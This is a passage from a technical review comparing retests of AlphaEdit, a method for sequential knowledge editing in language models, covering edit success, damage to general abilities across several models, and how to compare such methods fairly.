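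They also tried five newer models, choosing the layers and other settings themselves. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B, 97.5% in Llama 3.2 3B and 91.7% in Llama 3.2 1B. It was only 48.9% in Phi-3 and 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B.

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence for or against AlphaEdit. Before any edit, the model assigned about equal probability to "Paris" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", and it gave the false answer the higher probability in 46% of CounterFact cases. Yet the text it generated was fluent and factually sound, so the test was a poor measure of its factual knowledge, perhaps because the model is designed for prompts in a chat format.

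The test worked on Gemma 2 after a correction to how it handled tokens, but the edits failed. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the token's vector. Suresh and Hariharan argue that this undermines the null-space guarantee, but it cannot do so for a fully protected key, because if W's output for that key stays the same, so does the rescaled output. The rescaling more plausibly explains why the edits failed to produce the new answers, since the method assumes that a change in W's output reaches the token's vector unaltered.

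### From 2,000 to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits in four models. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

They suggest the free directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits, and leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. An artifact is more likely. At 5,000 edits, GPT-J's scores on the general tasks were at most 0.10 lower than before editing. Llama 3 8B had fallen from 0.43 to 0.11 on HellaSwag, but still scored 0.86 on judging film reviews and 0.52 on MMLU. A model that had lost all preference between old and new answers, and whose text had become highly repetitive, should not score this well.

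The results at 10,000 edits are more believable because Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit lasted much longer in GPT-J than in Llama 3.

The study's results on general abilities are more informative. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

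| Edits | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The results up to 3,000 edits support the original claim for Llama 3 8B. After that, its MMLU score fell to near 0.1 over several thousand edits. Suresh and Hariharan describe the decline as gradual rather than catastrophic, but scores on BoolQ and XSTest dropped sharply between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. Llama 3.2 3B lost most of its MMLU score within the first 1,000 edits. After 2,000 edits, its MMLU score was 0.09 and its efficacy on CounterFact was 97.5%, so a model can score almost perfectly on editing after losing much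 of its general ability.

They also describe XSTest as comparatively stable, because three of the four models stayed near the same low score of 0.33. But a model that gives every item in a balanced two-class test the same label also scores 0.33, averaged over the two classes. The constant score therefore suggests that these models could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones, or never could in this test.

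*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B scored at chance level on MMLU after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. The study is mainly about how editing affects whether a model relies on its own memory or on documents in the prompt. After such a large loss of general knowledge, poor use of documents may be one symptom of broad damage, so tests of evidence use need to be read alongside tests of general ability. The MMLU result also contrasts with the 84.6% efficacy that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5 7B after more than 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, although the two experiments measured different things.

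### AlphaEdit when the model has to write the answer

Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit under free generation, with a second language model judging the answers. They edited all the facts in two test sets into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one after another. The second set, WikiData-counterfact, contains false statements about popular subjects. They compared AlphaEdit with SCR, which puts the new fact in the prompt.

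| Test set and method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Derived questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| zsRE, AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| zsRE, SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 16.0 |
| WikiData, unedited | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 30.2 |
| WikiData, AlphaEdit | 30.5 | 25.6 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| WikiData, SCR | 88.2 | 87.0 | 32.9 | 28.4 |

On zsRE, AlphaEdit kept working over longer editing sequences than MEMIT and ROME. Its success rate on edited questions was 83% after one edit, 80% after 500 and 74% after 1,000. MEMIT's was 71% after 500 edits and zero after 1,000, while ROME's had fallen to 2% after 50.

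The WikiData results are much worse. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30.2% to 1.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing knowledge stays intact. This may be partly because the subjects are popular, since Ma and colleagues found popular facts harder to edit. The keys of well-known subjects may also be closer to those of many other facts.

Ren and colleagues also used editing to add events, such as a company's founding and the appointment of its chief executive, by splitting each event into separate facts. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 answered 14.2% of the questions about these events correctly, compared with 53.0% with SCR. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 56.7% to 20.0%.

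Ren and colleagues' measurements inside the model help explain this mixture of success and damage. Fang and colleagues had reported, based on two-dimensional plots, that internal vectors keep their original distribution after editing. Ren and colleagues compared the vectors' main directions of variation in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 before and after editing, with 1 meaning full agreement. After all the zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, the ten strongest directions still scored 0.96 but the top 100 scored 0.45, which suggests that AlphaEdit preserved the coarse structure of the vectors but not the finer structure. With ROME, even the top ten scored close to zero after 100 edits.

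AlphaEdit transferred poorly to other models. In Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on 37.7% of single zsRE edits, compared with 57.4% for ROME. Because these were single edits, damage from earlier edits cannot explain the failures. The projection may have left too few free directions, or other settings may not have suited the model. Ren and colleagues report that they could not complete the AlphaEdit experiments for Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. They attribute the differences between models to AlphaEdit's sensitivity to settings and architecture.

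On the reasoning model described earlier, 100 AlphaEdit edits left mathematical performance almost unchanged, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 28.8% to 24.8%. The test set is small enough that this four-point drop may be due to chance.

### Why the retests disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experimental conditions are set side by side:

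| Study | Model | Edits | Edits per update | An edit succeeds if | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 100 | new answer beats old | 98.9 |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 100 | new answer beats old | 69.4 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 20,877 | 1 | new answer beats old | 66.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | over 1,000 | 1 | judge accepts written answer | 69.5 |

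The scores in the last column are misleading without their baselines. When the test only compares two answers, a model with no preference scores about 50%, so 69.4% is a poor result. Under free generation, the unedited model scored 2.7%, so Ren and colleagues' 69.5% means most of the edits still worked.

Batch size matters as much as the number of edits. The original test made 2,000 edits in only 20 weight updates, whereas Ren and colleagues updated the weights more than 1,000 times. The 3,000 edits that left general abilities intact were made in 30 updates, or 60 in a repetition with half the batch size. These tests therefore do not show that a model would keep its general abilities after 3,000 edits made one at a time.

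Differences between models are harder to interpret because each model needs its own layers, optimization settings, protected sample and eigenvalue cut-off. Suresh and Hariharan derived new settings from general rules, so a failure in Gemma 2 or Phi-3 could come from those settings as well as from the method. The choice of general task also affects how stable a model appears after editing. GPT-J's MMLU score fell only from 0.19 to 0.16 after 10,000 edits, but it started so low that it had little room to fall.

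A fair comparison would give every method the same model, facts, order and batch size, and tune each method for that model with equal effort, using facts outside the test. It would report the size and source of the protected sample and how many directions the cut-off leaves free. At the end of the sequence, it would test all the edits with free-form questions, including reworded ones. It would also test general abilities, including arithmetic and programming, which a sample of Wikipedia facts may not protect, using tasks on which the unedited model scores well above guessing. The results would include runs that fail or cannot finish, because leaving them out makes a method that works only on some models look more useful than it is.
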